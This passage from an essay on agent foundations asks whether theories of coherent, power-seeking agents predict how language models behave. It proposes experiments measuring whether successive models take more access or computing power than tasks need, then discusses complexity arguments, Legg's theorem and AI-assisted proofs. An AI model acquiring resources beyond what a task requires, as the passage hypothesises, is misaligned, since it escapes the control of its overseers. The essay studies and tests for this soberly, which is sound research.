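None of these theories led people to expect that the first capable general-purpose systems would come from predicting text. A language model trained only this way will continue a murderer's confession as readily as a recipe. It can produce the words of someone with a goal without having that goal. Further training turns it into an assistant, but its apparent goals still depend heavily on context, as the experiments with GPT-5's instructions and the extra sentence about collaboration show. One could keep the utility function fixed by making it depend on the instructions, but it would then be little help in predicting what the system will do under new ones.

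Hägele and colleagues think we should have expected this, because a language model moves from one internal state to the next, and almost none of the possible systems that work this way consistently optimise a fixed goal. That is a reason not to assume that optimisers will appear by accident. But it is weak evidence about what training can achieve, since almost none of the possible programs play good chess either, and developers routinely train ones that do.

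Defenders reply that the theories concern more capable agents than we have now. Turner and colleagues say they make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. The reply is reasonable, since a chatbot that forgets its task is a poor test of a theory of ideal agents. But AI systems are becoming much better at long tasks. Levine reports that by May 2026 they could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours, succeeding about half the time. If defenders always expect the predicted behaviour only from systems slightly more capable than the best current one, nothing AI systems do can count as evidence against the theories.

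A fair test would define capability without mentioning coherence or power, for example by the length of tasks a system can finish. Researchers could then give successive generations of models tasks in which extra access or computing power would help but isn't necessary, and record how often the models take more than they need. They could also vary the instructions to see whether the models' goals become more stable. If models became far more capable over several generations but took no more resources and remained just as easy to redirect, that would count against the forecasts.

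Defenders might answer that developers had trained those models not to seek power. That could be true, but defenders would then be conceding that training matters more than the number of possible goals that favour power. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare equally capable models with different amounts of such training. If models without it also didn't seek extra resources when these would help, safety training couldn't explain the failure of the prediction.

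## Is agency too complex for a unified theory?

One explanation for this record is that agency is irreducibly complex, so no short theory could have done much better. People use "irreducibly complex" to mean at least four different things, and not all of them would rule out a unified theory.

### Four senses of "irreducibly complex"

One person's tastes and memories may well have no short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Human choice isn't always like coin tossing, though, since prospect theory captured nearly all the predictable variation in the Zurich experiment.

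*No shortcut exists.* Some short programs behave in ways that nobody seems able to predict without running them. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and his favourite example is Rule 30, which produces rows of black and white cells. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour in the next row. Otherwise it copies that neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column looks random, and Wolfram suspects that no method of finding its millionth cell is much quicker than working through the rows. We may likewise have to run a chess program to learn its next move, but we can still predict that it will beat a beginner.

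*No general method can decide what every program will do.* Suppose we had a test that could tell whether any program will ever print the word "attack". We could take any program, block its usual output, and make it print "attack" when it finishes. Testing the modified program would tell us whether the original ever finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the argument to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. But his theorem rules out only a test that works for *every* program. A program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly never print "attack", and developers can choose to build programs they know how to check.

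*The category covers different kinds of things.* "Jade" refers to two different minerals, so no single chemical formula describes it. Slime moulds, firms and language models might likewise need separate theories. The cortex will also need more than one if it turns out to have several predictive mechanisms. But things that work differently can still obey the same law. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and the same aerodynamics applies to them all.

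A mixed bag would therefore rule out a unified theory only if the things in it also shared no constraints. The other three claims are about individual sequences and programs, so even if they were all true of agents, a short law could still describe something agents have in common.

### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's ideal predictor has a short definition and can learn any sequence that a computer can generate, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a program could be as simple and nearly as powerful. His predictors read the digits of a sequence so far and always output a guess for the next one. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

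For every such predictor, we can construct a sequence on which it gets every digit wrong, by making each digit the opposite of its guess. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the previous digit is wrong about every digit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. If the instruction takes 100 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor will fail on a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,100 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore be at least about *n* bits long.

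Legg also showed that slightly more than *n* bits are enough. His predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits and follows one that fits the digits so far. It needs a count of the programs that will print forever to determine how long to wait for output, and storing that count takes about *n* bits.

Above a certain level of complexity, we can't even prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Suppose we could prove that some program learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one like this, and output the predictor that the proof describes. The search program would need only the axioms, the search instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because any predictor this powerful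 must itself be complex. So if the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits.

Both results also apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. Legg concluded that work on very general prediction algorithms must eventually become mainly experimental.

Legg's theorem rules out a short computer program for an extremely powerful agent. It doesn't rule out general laws, because a law about agents doesn't have to reproduce their predictions. The theorem is itself a short law that holds for every predictor, however complicated. Similarly, a short formula relates the pressure of the air in a room to its temperature and volume, although nobody could write down the positions of all the molecules.

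The limit on proof is narrow too, because it applies only to the claim that a program learns *every* sequence up to a high complexity. We might still be able to prove that the same program learns every repeating sequence, or that it never prints "attack".

The sequences that require a complicated predictor are also very unusual. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to calculate. By the 300th digit, this allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. But this predictor is too slow to be practical, because it runs huge numbers of programs for huge numbers of steps. If we count computing time toward complexity, Legg's argument applies again, since a fast predictor will fail on a sequence that takes little longer to generate than the predictor takes to guess it. No practical agent can succeed everywhere,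 so a theory of successful agents has to specify the environments in which they succeed.

### Rival explanations

The theories' mixed record also has explanations that don't require agency to be complex. More than one could be true, but each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Agency is irreducibly complex | Large models keep beating short formulas, by more as data accumulates |
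| The theories are too general | Theories predict better when researchers narrow them, and combining them again adds nothing |
| Behaviour doesn't determine goals | More behavioural data doesn't help, but studying a system's insides or its training does |
| Researchers chose the wrong concepts | New concepts make several old problems easy at once, and separate groups arrive at the same ones |
| The field is young and small | Progress speeds up as more people join, without any change of concepts |

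The evidence for complexity is mixed. The large model Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised models, but researchers then used it to find a short formula that predicted choices equally well in one task. If they can do the same for other tasks, large models will be a way to find compact theories rather than a sign that none exist.

Some theories fit everything because they are too general. *A Natural History of Agency* (Hallgren, 2025) gives free energy formulas for growing tissue, strategic reasoning, the brain and AI systems. The formulas contain different quantities, so calling them all free energy adds no predictions beyond those each field could already make. Generality is a weaker explanation for the dispute over Newcomb's problem, where decision theories give definite and conflicting advice.

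Hidden goals can't explain that dispute either, because we know exactly what the woman wants and believes. Uncertainty about goals is a better explanation of why it is hard to forecast what a trained AI system will do.

Agent foundations is a young and small field, but economists have studied expected utility theory for 80 years. If the only thing missing were more researchers, expected utility theory should be in much better condition.

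That leaves the possibility that researchers chose the wrong concepts. Levine puts a thermostat, a chess program and a person who revises her own goals on a scale of increasing agency, but asks what increases along it. In the meantime, researchers measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, which doesn't require a definition of goals or beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are one attempt at better concepts. Another is Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which concerns how an agent's concepts form from the state it uses to make predictions. If the two theories identified the same concepts, that would be some evidence for both.

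It might also be possible to show that no concept of agency will work. Kant argued that there are only three possible concepts of God, and that none has enough content to prove that God exists. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* suggests doing the same for agency by listing every level of abstraction at which one could define it and showing that each definition has too little content. Computation passes this test because even its most abstract definition, which ignores speed and hardware, is enough to prove that Turing's machines and Church's system can compute the same things.

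Nobody has carried out this plan for agency. The definition "maximises some utility function" would probably fail the test, since it excludes almost nothing. "Succeeds at many long goals" is also abstract, but Richens and his colleagues used it to prove that such agents must have accurate world-models. Anyone attempting a refutation would have to explain why definitions of that sort can't lead much further.

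### Realism about rationality

AI safety researchers have had their own version of this argument. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, though the general idea is older, and people don't agree on what the dispute is about.

Ngo thought that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum, partly because brains and neural networks are so messy. The momentum of any everyday object is its mass times its velocity, but no biologist can calculate an organism's fitness from a few simple traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. For example, a thick coat helps a fox in Norway but would harm it in Egypt. A realist in Ngo's sense thinks that intelligence is more like momentum, and will find it natural to believe in an ideal decision theory and to think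 that inconsistent preferences are bad even if nobody can exploit them.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that a category can have a simple theory even if its members are complicated. We expect a fairly short theory of what shapes continents can have, even though we don't expect a short equation for the coastline of Africa. There are short laws about fitness too. Suppose half the bacteria in a population carry a gene that gives them 10% more offspring than the rest. In the next generation, 1.1 / (1.1 + 1), or about 52%, will carry it, whatever the gene does. Ngo answered this kind of point by saying that measuring success doesn't tell us how to build something successful.

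Another objection came from the study of algorithms. The usual way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Faster methods exist, but they are more complicated. If methods of reasoning also become more complicated as they improve, there may be no simple description of the best one. Kosoy answered that there could still be a simple theory of how complicated a method must be to reach a given level of performance. Legg's theorem is a result of this kind for predictors.

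Abram Demski accepted that rationality is more like fitness than like momentum, but he didn't think this made it less worth studying. Biologists gained a great deal from the theory of evolution, and he hopes for a comparable theory of rational agents.

Sceptics doubt that such a theory would be precise enough to build on. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath, because the circuits almost never make errors. Engineers can therefore stack many layers of such parts. Doctors can conclude from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but this conclusion is only one step away from the theory. Getting from a theory of ideal reasoning to machine learning, and from there to a safe AI system, takes more steps, and errors could build up along the way.

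People have built successful companies and governments using imprecise theories, but they also experimented a lot and corrected their mistakes. An imprecise theory of agency would be more useful to developers who can do the same than to those who have to get a powerful system right the first time.

Ngo later separated the question of whether intelligence follows laws from whether *perfect* rationality makes sense. One organism can be fitter than another, but it isn't clear what a perfectly fit organism would be. Similarly, laws could describe how real agents improve even if those agents aren't improving towards anything described by AIXI or ideal decision theories. I think this is the most useful distinction in the debate, because people often present evidence against an ideal agent as evidence against any theory of agency.

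Optimists can point to thermodynamics and information theory. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. An engine working between 227°C and 27°C can turn at most 40% of the heat it absorbs into work, whether it uses steam or air. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a similar limit for communication. If a line randomly flips 11% of the binary digits sent through it, no code can reliably carry more than about half a bit of message per digit. Richens and his colleagues' theorem resembles these results because it applies to every agent that succeeds at long goals, whatever its design.

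Health is a less hopeful comparison. Doctors can usually tell a sick child from a healthy one, but they have no equation for health that also covers salmon and oak trees. Medicine has made progress by studying particular organs and diseases instead.

Measurement explains part of the difference. Engineers could measure temperature before Carnot, and telegraph operators could count errors before Shannon. We can measure how often an agent succeeds at a given task, but measures of its goals or its degree of agency still depend on the observer's choices. Until researchers can agree on those choices, health may be the closer analogy.

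### Are definitions the bottleneck?

AI systems have made finding proofs much cheaper. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had made ten advances in mathematics, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, Quanta Magazine reported. According to OpenAI, none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, and each solution cost under $2,000 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

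If a shortage of proofs had been holding back the theory of agency, the theory should now advance quickly, because people working with AI have found some of its open problems easy enough to solve. Duclaux and colleagues settled the match-up between FairBot and the seemingly generous program, resolved other questions that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open in 2022, and refuted one of the examples from that earlier work. Duclaux's group itself designed the definitions and theorem statements that its AI agents worked from.

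*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in a neighbouring field. People put considerable effort into specifying the question and the mathematical model. An AI agent then took about nine and a half hours to derive theorems about what attention, a central component of most language models, can compute.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, has the same limitation. According to Anthropic (2026), its organisers think most modern research is working out what the question is, rather than solving well-specified problems. They test only proofs because they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce useful definitions.

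These cases suggest that good definitions are now scarcer than proofs, but some theorems are also missing. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with every opponent except those with one particular source code. It cooperates with a FairBot limited to proofs of *k* symbols, but only because its own search, which has the same limit, finds nothing. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove within *k* symbols that this search fails. Every definition here is exact, but the outcome is still unknown because it depends on whether a proof of about *k* symbols can show that no proof of up to *k* symbols ends in a contradiction, which is an open question in logic.

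It is also too early to conclude much from the lack of a theory, since proofs have been this easy to produce for only a few months. And a shortage of good definitions could mean either that researchers haven't found the right ones or that none exist.

AI systems could help to tell these possibilities apart, because researchers can now propose a definition of agency and have AI quickly prove what it implies for thermostats, animals, firms and language models. A good definition should yield theorems that apply to several of these and are new to specialists. If many serious attempts produced only truisms, or theorems that each applied to one kind of system, we would have much better evidence than we do now that agency is a collection of different phenomena.
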